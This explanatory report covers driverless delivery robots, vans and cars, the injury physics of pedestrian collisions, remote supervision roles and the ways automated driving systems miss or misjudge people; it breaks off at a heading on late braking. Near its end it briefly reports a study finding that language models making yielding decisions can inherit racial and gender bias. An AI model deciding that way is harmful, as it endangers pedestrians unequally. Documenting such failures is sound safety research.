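# Driverless delivery vehicles: the risk to pedestrians and the case for human oversight

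## What driverless delivery is and where people remain in it

Driverless delivery is the transport of meals, groceries and parcels in vehicles that drive themselves with nobody on board. Most of it happens on the last leg, from a shop, kitchen or local depot to the customer, so the vehicles work on pavements, at crossings and along residential kerbs, where people walk. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, including the steering, braking and watching that a courier used to do. People still load and unload the goods, and remote staff monitor the fleet, some closely and some hardly at all. The operating company is the firm that runs the vehicles and is responsible for them day to day.

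### Three kinds of machine

A sidewalk robot is a small delivery vehicle that travels on pavements and crossings at about walking or cycling pace. Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, runs one of the largest fleets. According to the company's *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, its robot weighs about 80 lb (36 kg) without cargo and moves at about 4 mph (6.4 km/h). It has twelve cameras, radar and sensors that measure distance by timing reflected light. Wevolver, a site that collects engineering specifications, lists a maximum load of 10 kg and about twelve hours of driving per charge. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong and Simoni, 2026) gives a typical range of 5–10 km. Coco Robotics has robots in Los Angeles, Miami, Chicago and Helsinki. *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reported that Coco's robots would start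 carrying orders for the food platform Deliveroo in London's Canary Wharf in October 2026, and later in Milton Keynes, Leeds and other English towns.

Dot, a robot from the American delivery company DoorDash, weighs 350 lb (159 kg) and reaches 20 mph (32 km/h) (Fortune, 2025), making it more than four times as heavy as Starship's robot and five times as fast. It is built for roads and bike lanes as well as pavements (DoorDash, 2025). The Robot Report lists eight outside cameras, four radars and three lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) among its sensors. In a presentation to Kentucky legislators, DoorDash set out rules for a class of "personal delivery devices" that weigh up to 500 lb empty and travel at up to 10 mph near pedestrians and 20 mph elsewhere. The law would treat them like pedestrians or cyclists. The same legal class would cover Starship's robot at walking pace and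 a machine six times its weight at the speed of city traffic, though the two pose very different risks to pedestrians.

A driverless delivery van is a cargo vehicle, usually without a cab, that drives itself on public roads. China has by far the most of them, chiefly from two makers, Zelos and Neolix. China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (2026) describes a Neolix van in the southern city of Foshan that is about the size of a golf cart and drives in ordinary traffic. Such vans typically combine cameras, radar and lidar. The Californian firm Nuro designed its R2 delivery van to fit the American class of low-speed vehicles, which is limited to a speed of 25 mph (40 km/h) and a loaded weight of 3,000 lb (about 1,360 kg). Larger Chinese models carry about a tonne of goods. The vans mostly keep to set routes between depots, shops and parcel stations. In Shenzhen, 837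 of them served 2,890 routes in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous vehicles boost smart logistics in Shenzhen, China's Guangdong* (2026).

An ordinary car or van can also carry an ADS. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has delivered meals around Phoenix for Uber Eats and DoorDash. Its electric cars weigh more than two tonnes, use cameras, radar and lidar, and travel at the speed of surrounding traffic. They stay off the pavement, so the customer walks out to the kerb and opens the boot.

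### One delivery, from loading to handover

At a parcel outlet in Foshan, a courier named Wang Kangkang fills a Neolix van with bags of parcels, shuts the cargo door and taps "depart" on a phone. The van drives 3 km to a neighbourhood parcel station in about 20 minutes, an average of about 9 km/h including stops. On the way it passes traffic lights, crosses a speed bump and follows a narrow lane. Wang told China Daily that the route is fixed and that the van does not need to be watched the whole way.

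Before the van, couriers made this run on electric three-wheelers, and 1,000 parcels took at least two trips. The outlet estimates that its couriers now spend about 40% less time shuttling back and forth. They use the time to collect parcels and carry others to people's doors. The van has replaced a driver on the middle stretch, but a courier still makes the final walk. A sidewalk robot removes the courier altogether. Kitchen or shop staff put the order in the compartment, the robot crosses the neighbourhood alone, and the customer opens the lid to collect it.

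Driving is only part of a courier's job, though. A courier also chooses where to stop at the kerb, checks for people behind when reversing out of a dead end, carries the parcel the last few metres, and notices trouble. The ADS takes over the stopping and reversing, and station staff, the customer or a remaining courier carries the parcel. No one obviously takes over noticing trouble. An ADS detects what its sensors reach and its software can classify, whereas a courier may hear a shout from behind, guess that a child is about to run back for a ball, or get out after a bump to see what it was. When the vehicle is empty, someone elsewhere has to notice trouble, or it may go unnoticed.

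### How the vehicle drives, and where it has to stop

Between loading and handover the ADS repeats a cycle many times a second:

1. Sense: the cameras, radar and other sensors collect raw images and echoes.
2. Detect: software picks out of that data the things that matter, such as a kerb, a parked car or a woman stepping off the pavement, and works out where the vehicle itself is.
3. Predict: it estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds.
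4. Plan: it chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of them.
5. Act: it sends commands to the motor, brakes and steering.

An error early in the cycle affects every later step, since the vehicle can't plan to give way to a person its detection software has missed. Delay also matters because the vehicle keeps moving. At full speed, a Starship robot travels 18 cm in a tenth of a second, and Dot travels about 90 cm.

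Starship Technologies' *Videos about Starship Robots* describes a simple version of the planning step. The robot has a "situational awareness bubble" around it, and it slows down for an object beside it and stops for one in front. This caution slows deliveries; Tong and Simoni cite a figure from Jennings and Figliozzi (2019) that sidewalk robots spend 30% of their transit time waiting for pedestrians. They also cite video observations by Gehrke and colleagues (2023) on a university campus, where pedestrians, too, changed course to avoid the robots. An operating company that wants quicker trips can make its robots less cautious, which is worse for pedestrians, or route them around crowds. Tong and Simoni studied the second option. They simulated pedestrians and obstacles in central Stockholm and had the software choose routes that still work well when travel times turn out long, instead of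 the shortest routes. This made arrival times more reliable, especially for robots that behave more conservatively around people.

The operating company or a regulator approves each ADS only for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The fixed route in Foshan is a very narrow example. Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes an early robot from 2017, now in the group's collection, that worked within 6 km of its starting point in neighbourhoods Starship had already mapped. Some limits depend on the ADS itself. For example, a robot that must keep to 10 mph near pedestrians can do so reliably only if it detects them.

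A driverless delivery vehicle should come to a safe stop when it reaches its operating limits, a sensor fails, or its software cannot interpret the way ahead. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. A van usually reaches it by pulling over, and a sidewalk robot by standing still. Whether standing still is safe depends on where the robot is. A robot that stops halfway across a road, or in front of a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement, puts other people at risk, and a person then usually has to intervene.

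### The people who supervise

Companies use "supervised" and "monitored" for several different jobs, which differ most in who brakes for a pedestrian. A safety driver rides in a test vehicle. A remote supervisor may monitor vehicles, respond to their requests for guidance, or drive them.

| Role | What the person does | Who brakes for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sits on board a test vehicle, watches the road and takes over if the ADS errs | The ADS, with the person as backup |
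| Remote monitoring | Watches video or status data from one or many vehicles and raises the alarm | The ADS |
| Remote assistance | Gives advice or permission, for example to pass a blocked lane, while the ADS keeps control of steering and braking | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a data link | The remote supervisor |

A person doing remote monitoring or remote assistance may be watching the scene but have no part in an emergency stop, because the ADS acts, or fails to act, before anyone can respond. They can mostly help with slower tasks, such as refusing permission for a doubtful manoeuvre, sending help, calling an ambulance, or taking a vehicle that is driving badly off the street.

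It is hard to tell from company statements which of these jobs exists. Starship's undated safety page describes its robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". The University of New Mexico told robot customers that the aim was 99% autonomous operation and that a human could take control at any time, which is remote driving. By April 2026, Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) described the robots as operating "without active human supervision" and put them at Level 4, the grade on the industry's scale for a system that drives itself within its limits and reaches a safe stop without human help. Supervision may well have decreased as the software improved. But the statements may also describe much the same arrangement, since a robot can run without *active* supervision and still have a person on call.

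The 99% figure also means little without a unit. Starship reports 10 million deliveries, 22 million kilometres and about 200 million road crossings, or roughly 2.2 km and 20 crossings per delivery. If the remaining 1% were a share of distance, people would be steering for about 22 metres of an average trip. If it were a share of crossings, people would be helping with about 1,250 of the current 125,000 crossings a day, and at crossings the small robots meet cars as well as pedestrians.

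Dot, at the other end, "cannot be remotely operated by humans", according to road.cc's *Are 20mph autonomous delivery robots coming to a bike lane*. That rules out remote driving, but someone might still monitor or assist it. The rules that DoorDash presented in Kentucky don't settle this either, since they allow a personal delivery device to run with or without a person actively controlling it.

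### Fleets and costs

China's fleet has grown quickly. The country's State Post Bureau counted more than 6,000 driverless delivery vehicles in large-scale use at the end of 2024. Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China’s Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*, citing data from a transport association, gives 35,000 for the end of 2025 and 47,000 three months later. *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Economic Daily*, reports a survey by the China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing that put the number at more than 55,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice that of a year before. Different bodies made these counts and may have counted different things, but that can't explain growth this large. The vans still carry only 0.7% of the country's express parcels.

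About 60% of the 55,000 vans replace human work on the last leg, and the motive is to save money. A van costs about 2,500 yuan a month spread over three years, while a courier in one of the largest cities costs 7,000 to 9,000 yuan. 刘 puts the yearly saving in labour at more than 2 billion yuan. That is roughly the total if each van replaces one courier, since 33,000 vans saving 4,500 to 6,500 yuan a month would save 1.8 to 2.6 billion yuan a year. This assumption seems too generous given what happened at the Foshan outlet, where the van took over one stretch of the work and the couriers kept their jobs. The cost of short transfers there fell by about 30%, compared with the 64% to 72% implied by the monthly costs.

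Yicai Global found delivery platforms quoting less than 2,000 yuan a month per van in tenders, which is below break-even. A company that sells at a loss has a reason to assign more vehicles to each remote supervisor.

The American and European delivery fleets are much smaller and consist mostly of sidewalk robots. Starship had more than 3,000 robots in the United States and seven European countries in April 2026. About 1,200 served American campuses, according to Food On Demand, which leaves some 1,800 for Europe and for American sites off campus. Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it would leave the campuses and move those robots to grocery delivery on both continents. The company estimates that its robots already make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. Serve Robotics (2026), which Uber spun off in 2021, has deployed more than 2,000 robots in the United States,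 but an average of 792 made deliveries each day in the second quarter, including indoor hospital robots. The smaller number is the relevant one for a crash rate. Chinese vans are also arriving in Europe. Neolix announced in the press release *Autonomous Delivery Firm Neolix Expands European Presence* (2026) that it holds a certificate from the German testing body TÜV Rheinland.

Companies' figures differ on whether sidewalk robots save money yet. Starship says each delivery costs it $3 to $4 less than one by a human rider. Serve took in $3.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $12.0 million on providing the service, before research and overheads. For each hour a robot was available, Serve spent roughly $13 on the service and took in less than $4. Advertising supplied nearly half of its revenue from food delivery.

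Deliveroo expects most of its orders still to involve human riders, according to TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon*. Browning describes robots taking short, low-margin trips while riders take the longer ones. The driver a machine replaces also varies by place. In Foshan it is a courier on an electric three-wheeler, in London a rider, and in an American suburb often someone in a private car. Is the machine safer for pedestrians than the driver it replaces, and what can a human supervisor, who is usually somewhere else, do to make pedestrians safer?

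## What a collision does to a pedestrian: calculations and crash tests

How badly a vehicle hurts a pedestrian depends on its speed, the part of the body it hits and the way the person lands. Engineers usually start with kinetic energy, the energy an object has because it is moving:

E = ½mv²

Here m is the mass in kilograms, v is the speed in metres per second, and E is the energy in joules (J). Because the formula squares the speed, a vehicle going twice as fast has four times the energy.

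| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot | 35 kg | 6 km/h | 49 J |
| DoorDash's Dot, at its proposed limit near pedestrians | 159 kg | 16 km/h | 1,600 J |
| Dot at full speed | 159 kg | 32 km/h | 6,300 J |
| Driverless delivery van | 1,000 kg | 40 km/h | 62,000 J |
| Electric car with an ADS | 2,000 kg | 40 km/h | 123,000 J |

The van has nearly 1,300 times the energy of the sidewalk robot. Its greater mass accounts for a factor of 29 and its greater speed for a factor of 44.

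Most of the van's energy never reaches the pedestrian, though, because the van barely slows down when it hits someone. If the person is standing still, the impact can put at most ½μv² into crushing and bending the vehicle and the person, where v is the vehicle's speed and μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines their masses. With an 80 kg adult, this is about 4,600 J for the van and 34 J for the robot, a ratio of about 135. Doubling the van's mass would add only 4% to its figure. Once a vehicle is much heavier than a person, adding mass barely increases this energy, which still rises with the square of the speed.

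### Falls

A sidewalk robot can injure a person by knocking them over, even though it has little kinetic energy. Its bumper hits an adult at about shin height, well below the centre of mass. When an 80 kg adult topples and their centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases about 700 J, some 14 times the robot's kinetic energy. A head that fell freely from 1.7 m would hit the ground at 21 km/h. Knees and outstretched arms normally slow a fall, but someone who didn't see the robot coming may not react in time.

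How a pedestrian lands greatly affects how severe the head injury is. In the computer simulations in *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury*, pedestrians who landed head first had the worst head injuries, whatever type of vehicle hit them. Landing on the torso cushioned the head more than landing on the arms or legs did.

### Crash tests with small machines

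Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, measured both the impact and the fall that followed. At a Swiss car-crash laboratory, they used Qolo, a wheeled device for people with lower-body disabilities. It weighs 60 kg empty and 133 kg with the dummy passenger they used. A rail system drove it into standing dummies representing a 15 kg child, about the size of a three- to five-year-old, and an 81.5 kg man. The child dummy took 14 impacts, to the head, chest and lower legs, and the adult dummy took five, all to the lower legs.

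The device hit the dummies at 1.0, 1.5 or 3.1 m/s (3.6, 5.4 or 11.1 km/h). The top speed represents a robot moving at about 6 km/h towards someone who is walking towards it, so a robot that never exceeds walking pace can still collide with a pedestrian at that speed.

Sensors recorded forces, accelerations and how far the child's chest caved in. For the head, Paez-Granados and Billard calculated the head injury criterion (HIC), a standard measure in car testing:

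HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × ā²·⁵

Here ā is the average acceleration of the head between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. The analyst picks the interval of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the highest value. The researchers then converted the head and chest readings into the chance of a serious injury (grade 3 or above on the six-grade Abbreviated Injury Scale). The car industry treats a 5% chance as acceptable.

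| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg device: serious injury | Very low (HIC 10) | Very low (HIC 44) | 14% (HIC 549) |
| Child's chest, 60 kg device: serious injury | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg device: serious injury | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Adult's shin, 133 kg device: fracture | 8% | 15% | 33% |

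The risk to the child rises steeply somewhere between 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The researchers ran no tests between those speeds, so they fitted a computer model to the head impacts to fill the gap. According to the model, a child aged 3 to 12 has a 5% chance of a skull fracture at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. Starship's robot at full speed, about 1.8 m/s, would exceed that speed even if the child were standing still.

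In the model, increasing the robot's weight above 20 kg made little difference to head injuries, since even a 20 kg robot far outweighs a small child's 2.7 kg head. A light sidewalk robot would therefore injure a child's head almost as badly as a heavy one at the same speed. Covering the robot in rubber instead of nylon helped far more, reducing the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%. Paez-Granados and Billard still rated a lower speed near vulnerable people as the most effective measure, followed by soft materials.

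Once the dummies fell, the speed of the first impact mattered little. Hitting the concrete would have caused a serious head injury in seven of the 14 child trials and in one of the three adult falls. But a dummy can't step back or put out a hand, so these counts show how bad a fall can be, not how often a bump from a robot makes a real person fall.

The percentages are also rough. The researchers tested most combinations of speed and body part only once, and they had to scale the children's risks from adult data because there is little data on injured children. Older people probably do worse than the adult figures suggest. Paez-Granados and Billard put the fracture risk of pedestrians over 70 at 1.68 times the usual level for men and 1.89 times for women, and people over 65 also fall more often and take longer to recover. Wheelchair users sit with their head and chest nearer the height of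 a robot, and a knock could tip the chair, but the tests involved only standing pedestrians. The tests also don't cover Dot, whose proposed limit of 16 km/h near pedestrians is well above the highest speed tested, even before adding the pedestrian's own speed.

More recent trials focused on whether robots detect obstacles and stop. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of cleaning robots in two German cities. In Ulm, a robot built to clean a pedestrian underpass stopped in time to avoid a black cylinder, a standard test object. In Stuttgart, a park-cleaning robot detected most objects, but its camera had no safety rating. The researchers examined its bumper more thoroughly because the bumper did have one, but a bumper can stop the robot only after it has touched someone.

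### Vans and cars

The first impact from a heavy vehicle isn't necessarily worse than that from a small one. *Pedestrian Safety in Frontal Tram Collision, Part 1* reports 32 dummy tests with Prague trams at 5 to 20 km/h. In the frontal impacts, not counting the fall that follows, the HIC never exceeded 300, little more than half the value for the child's head in the Swiss tests at 11 km/h.

For higher speeds, researchers can study real crashes. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. With the sample's average values for age, sex and vehicle height filled in, their formula for the chance of a serious or fatal injury becomes:

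p = 1 / (1 + e^(4.35 − 0.091v))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. The chance is 10%, a common threshold for a "safe" impact speed, at 24 km/h, and it reaches 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death stays low for longer and then climbs quickly. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the summary from the American insurers' institute where Monfort and Mueller did the work, puts it at 1% at 32 km/h, 19% at 56 km/h and over 80% at 80 km/h. Age matters too. At 32 km/h the full formula gives a 75-year-old about a 38% chance of serious injury, twice that of the average pedestrian in the sample.

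Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample to match police-reported crashes across the country. A pedestrian who gets up and walks away may never appear in police records, so the curve probably overstates the danger of light contacts. The sample also contains no cabless delivery vans, so how well the curve applies to them depends partly on the shape of their fronts.

A taller front hits an adult in the pelvis or torso instead of the legs, and a child in the chest or head. It also tends to throw the person forward onto the road, where the vehicle may run them over, while a low bonnet tends to scoop them up. Monfort and Mueller estimated that a pedestrian hit at 56 km/h has a 52% chance of serious injury from a car of median height and a 91% chance from a pickup whose bonnet edge is about 33 cm higher. At 24 km/h, the estimates were 9% for the car and 11% for the pickup. A tall delivery van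 travelling at low speed is therefore only slightly more dangerous to adults than a lower vehicle at the same speed.

The sample excluded children, so that reassurance doesn't apply to them. Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more*, pooled 24 studies of pedestrians and cyclists. The odds that a crash was fatal were higher with an SUV, pickup or small van than with an ordinary car, by 44% in samples of adults or all ages and by 82% for children.

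Researchers disagree about how much a car's weight matters. IIHS says that it plays no major role, since any car vastly outweighs a person, and the calculation with μ supports this. But Goodman, Edwards and Laverty (2025), in *Do Sports Utility Vehicles (SUVs) Cause More Severe Injuries to Pedestrians*, found a strong link between weight and injury severity in British police data on 359,003 injured pedestrians and cyclists. For children under ten, the odds of death were 3.75 times as high with cars of 2,050 kg or more as with cars under 1,550 kg. However, heavy cars are usually tall, and they analysed weight and height in separate models, so their result can't separate the two effects. Height seems the more likely cause, because there is a clear mechanism for it.

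The height of a vehicle's underside also affects injuries. Frazier and Flanders (2025), in *Review of Literature Addressing Effects of Pedestrian Safety-Related Test Requirements*, found simulation studies that link high ground clearance to torn knee ligaments and fractures near the knee. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, used German crash reconstructions to trace each pedestrian's worst injury to its source. The underside caused 20% of these injuries in collisions with trucks and buses, compared with 6% in collisions with passenger vehicles. A vehicle that keeps rolling after the first impact can thus injure a pedestrian more severely than the impact did.

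Flat-fronted driverless vehicles change the pattern of injury. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicle Front-End Geometry on Pedestrian Injury Redistribution*, Soica and Benea simulated impacts at 40 km/h and found lower head injury criterion (HIC) values with flat fronts than with sloping ones, because the pedestrian did not rotate onto the bonnet and windscreen. The flat fronts put much more force on the chest, exceeding 15,000 newtons with one design. A manufacturer that tested only for head injury could mistake a flat front for an improvement.

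Vehicle fronts can be designed to injure pedestrians less. Hu, Lin and colleagues ran 306 simulations of SUVs and pickups for *Effect of medium and tall hood leading edge vehicle front-end characteristics* (2026). Torso injuries were worst when the front edge of the bonnet was level with the middle of the pedestrian's breastbone or up to 15 cm below it, and rounder, softer edges reduced them. A cabless van has no driver's seat or windscreen, so its designers should have more freedom to lower and soften the front.

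### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking itself. Suppose that a person steps into the road 20 m ahead of a van travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), and that the van can brake at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. Braking takes 8.8 m whoever or whatever is driving, so the outcome depends on the reaction time. The last column applies Monfort and Mueller's curve for the average adult.

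| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Outcome | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | Stops after 14.4 m | None |
| 1.0 s | 11.1 m | Stops after 19.9 m, just short of the person | None |
| 1.25 s | 13.9 m | Hits the person at 22 km/h | 9% |
| 1.5 s | 16.7 m | Hits the person at 32 km/h | 18% |
| 1.8 s | 20 m | Hits the person at 40 km/h | 33% |

As the reaction time t increases from 1.0 to 1.8 seconds, the outcome changes from a near miss to an impact at full speed. An ADS that reliably reacted in 0.5 seconds would have a large advantage over a driver who took 1.5 seconds. If a remote supervisor had to do the braking, any delay on the data link would lengthen t, and the vehicle would travel another 1.1 m before braking for each extra tenth of a second.

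Even a quick reaction cannot always prevent a collision. If the person steps out from behind a parked car only 8 m ahead, the van hits them at about 12 km/h even if it brakes instantly. On a slippery road that allowed braking at only 4 m/s², the van would need 21 m to stop after a half-second reaction. A lower speed helps in all these cases. At 30 km/h on the dry road, the van stops in 17.5 m even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

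The crash tests and injury curves estimate the average harm per collision, but not how often collisions happen. The harm a fleet does per kilometre is that average multiplied by the number of people it hits per kilometre. If one in 100 robot collisions and one in three van collisions caused a serious injury, robots that hit people about 33 times as often per kilometre would cause as many serious injuries as the vans. Such a difference is conceivable because the robots spend nearly the whole trip among pedestrians.

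The stopping formula also takes for granted that the ADS detects the person at all, and t has to include the time this takes.

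## How a driverless vehicle can fail to detect or avoid a person

The sensors of an automated driving system (ADS) may not detect a pedestrian. Even if they do, the software may overlook the person, mistake them for something else, predict the wrong path for them or brake too late. After an impact, the vehicle may drive on because the software has not detected the contact.

### Glass

Clean glass lets much of a lidar's laser light through. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard* that the robot's map may then show open space where the glass stands. Cameras have a related problem, because a picture of a pane mostly shows the scene behind it or a reflection.

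In March 2026, two delivery robots drove into glass bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory, gives both companies' explanations. The first robot, from Serve Robotics, went through a pane on 22 March. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at the same time and the glass was hard to see even in the robot's video. He seems to have meant that the sensors missed the glass, not that they had broken. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026) included the company's statement that nobody had reported an injury.

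The second robot belonged to Coco Robotics. Dull light again made the glass hard to detect, but this time a remote operator had decided to avoid a post by going through the shelter. A remote supervisor who relies on the robot's cameras can miss the same obstacles as the robot.

Coco told its operators never to take a robot through a shelter, however clear the way looks. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Serve's change should help even when every sensor misses the glass, as long as the software has identified the shelter. It won't help with a glass door or shopfront that the company hasn't thought of. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, pointed out that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect and that a rainstorm can wash it clear. A robot might therefore pass a shelter safely for months and then hit it.

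Ultrasound can help because sound bounces off glass. In *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025), Hopkins, Murali and colleagues combined an ultrasonic sensor with a depth camera on a 280 g drone and carried the drone towards a pane by hand. With a clear pane straight ahead, the system detected the glass 96% of the time. At an angle of 5° this fell to 83%, and with objects behind the angled pane it fell to 41%. A sidewalk robot will often approach a shelter at an angle, with people waiting behind the glass. It might detect those people through the pane, plan a path that avoids them, and still hit the pane.

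Guo and colleagues used a camera to detect glass and lidar to measure the solid frame around it. On a wheeled robot that covered 2.1 km in and around buildings, their method mapped 82% of the glass, compared with at most 61% for earlier methods given the same camera view. It also put far fewer false obstacles on the map. Both results matter on a pavement, where a robot that stops for glass that isn't there may block someone's way.

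### Close to the body and behind parked vehicles

A sensor on the roof of a van can miss a small child standing next to the van. Suppose a lidar sits 2 m above the road and its lowest beam points 25° downwards. That beam passes over the head of a 0.9 m toddler standing less than 2.4 m from the sensor. A van needs extra sensors low on its body to cover this area, especially when it pulls away after a delivery and a child may be standing by the bumper.

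A vehicle can also detect a nearby object but misjudge its position. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark, compared roadside lidars with different numbers of laser beams. It reports that with a cheap 16-beam type, one detection program misplaced objects by an average of 23 cm and another by 31 cm, even at very close range. An error that large could equal the whole gap between a sidewalk robot and the person it is passing.

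A vehicle's sensors cannot detect a child who is completely hidden by a parked car. For example, a van might pass a row of parked cars at 40 km/h with a gap of 1 m. If a child runs out at 2.5 m/s when the van is 5.5 m away, the child reaches the van's path in 0.4 seconds. Even an ADS that reacts in 0.5 seconds will not have started braking by then, and the van will hit the child at full speed. At 20 km/h, the same van would stop after 5 m, just short of the child. The ADS therefore has to slow down before it can detect anyone. Delivery vehicles also create this hazard for other traffic when they stop at the kerb or in the lane and block the view.

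### People the software overlooks

Detection software finds people less reliably than cars. *Eyes All Around* (2026) tested all-round lidar in dense traffic, using average precision, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Cars scored 92% and pedestrians 67%, the lowest of all the classes. Pedestrians scored lowest mainly because few laser points land on a narrow body, other road users often block the view, and people vary so much in appearance.

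Researchers have also tested whether camera software misses some groups of people more often than others. In the best-known study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled thousands of pedestrians in street images by age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for one American set of images. They then ran eight detectors and compared miss rates (the share of people a detector fails to find) across these groups. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, but looked at posture and hidden body parts instead of age or skin tone.

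| Comparison | Difference in miss rate, in percentage points | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Children, compared with adults | 20.1 higher | Li and colleagues |
| Women, compared with men | 1.2 higher | Li and colleagues |
| Dark and light skin | 0.4 | Li and colleagues |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | 21.1 higher | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | 12.2 higher | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
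| Legs together, compared with a walking stance | 6.8 higher | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 higher | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |

The largest differences in detection concern children and people whose legs are hidden, so a child behind a low parked car is at a disadvantage for both reasons. The evidence on skin tone is weaker. Li and colleagues found almost no overall gap, but they had only 3,513 skin-tone labels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues also found that the gap between women and men was larger at night.

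None of these detectors is a complete ADS. Each analyzes single camera images, whereas a deployed vehicle usually combines several sensors and tracks people over time, so it should miss far fewer of them. One of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, YOLOX, belongs to a family that the Chinese company Baidu has used in its Apollo driving system, but the others are research models. The 2025 study reused four of the eight and added newer software. The older Cascade R-CNN missed 6% of pedestrians, while two general-purpose versions of the newer YOLOv12 missed 19% to 20% at the same setting.

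The disadvantage for children probably persists in deployed systems. A child half as tall and half as wide as an adult reflects about a quarter as many lidar points at the same distance. Li and colleagues also excluded pedestrians who were mostly hidden or appeared less than 50 pixels tall, so their results don't cover a child mostly hidden between parked cars.

A developer can reduce misses by making the software act on weaker evidence. Detectors give each possible person a confidence score, and the developer chooses the minimum score at which the vehicle responds. With the detector F2DNet, raising this threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the miss rate from 11% to 40%. With a low threshold, the software detects more people, but the vehicle also brakes for shadows and signposts.

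### Darkness, glare and rain

Track tests of ordinary cars show that darkness and a pedestrian's clothing can affect how well automatic emergency braking works. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. According to Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, a Honda and a Mazda hit the mannequin in 84% and 88% of runs, while a Subaru avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow when the clothing had reflective markings, which make a person easier for a human driver to see.

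Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. The American motoring association AAA found that emergency braking avoided the pedestrian dummy in 60% of night tests in 2025, up from none in 2019, though high-visibility clothing still caused problems (Carrier Management, 2025). These are driver-assistance systems, not full ADSs. A delivery vehicle with lidar should depend less on street lighting because lidar supplies its own light, but one that relies mainly on cameras could also have difficulty detecting people in the dark.

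Low sun can dazzle cameras and lidar, and bright signs can cause software to misread traffic lights. When a Starship robot crossed on red in Tallinn in October 2026, the company blamed night lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Raindrops and fog scatter laser light, and water on a lens blurs the picture. A vehicle may therefore detect a person later in rain, when it also needs more room to stop.

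### Wrong class, wrong path

After detecting something, the ADS has to classify it, because the class affects how the software expects it to move. Someone on an electric scooter looks much like someone on foot but may travel at 5 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s. If the software assumes the rider is walking, its prediction will be off by 3.6 m after one second. An unstable classification can be just as harmful. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software kept changing its classification of her and restarting its prediction of her path.

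Waymo has tested both kinds of error. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the company's researchers, describes a test-track scene in which a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing and enters the car's path, with a parked pickup blocking the view. The researchers also staged pedestrians breaking away from a crowd. Crowds are hard for an automated driving system because it has to follow each person separately and predict where each will go. Waymo's cars met groups of more than 20 people about 50 times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona.

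A prediction can also fail because the software does not account for how people and vehicles might affect each other. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that in the 2023 San Francisco crash, a Cruise robotaxi's software predicted paths for a pedestrian and another car that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that the two would collide.

Bias can also enter at the planning stage, where better sensors would not correct it. Human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias when deciding whether to give way to pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested language models on the same decisions and found that they can pick up this bias.

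### Late braking and unnoticed contact

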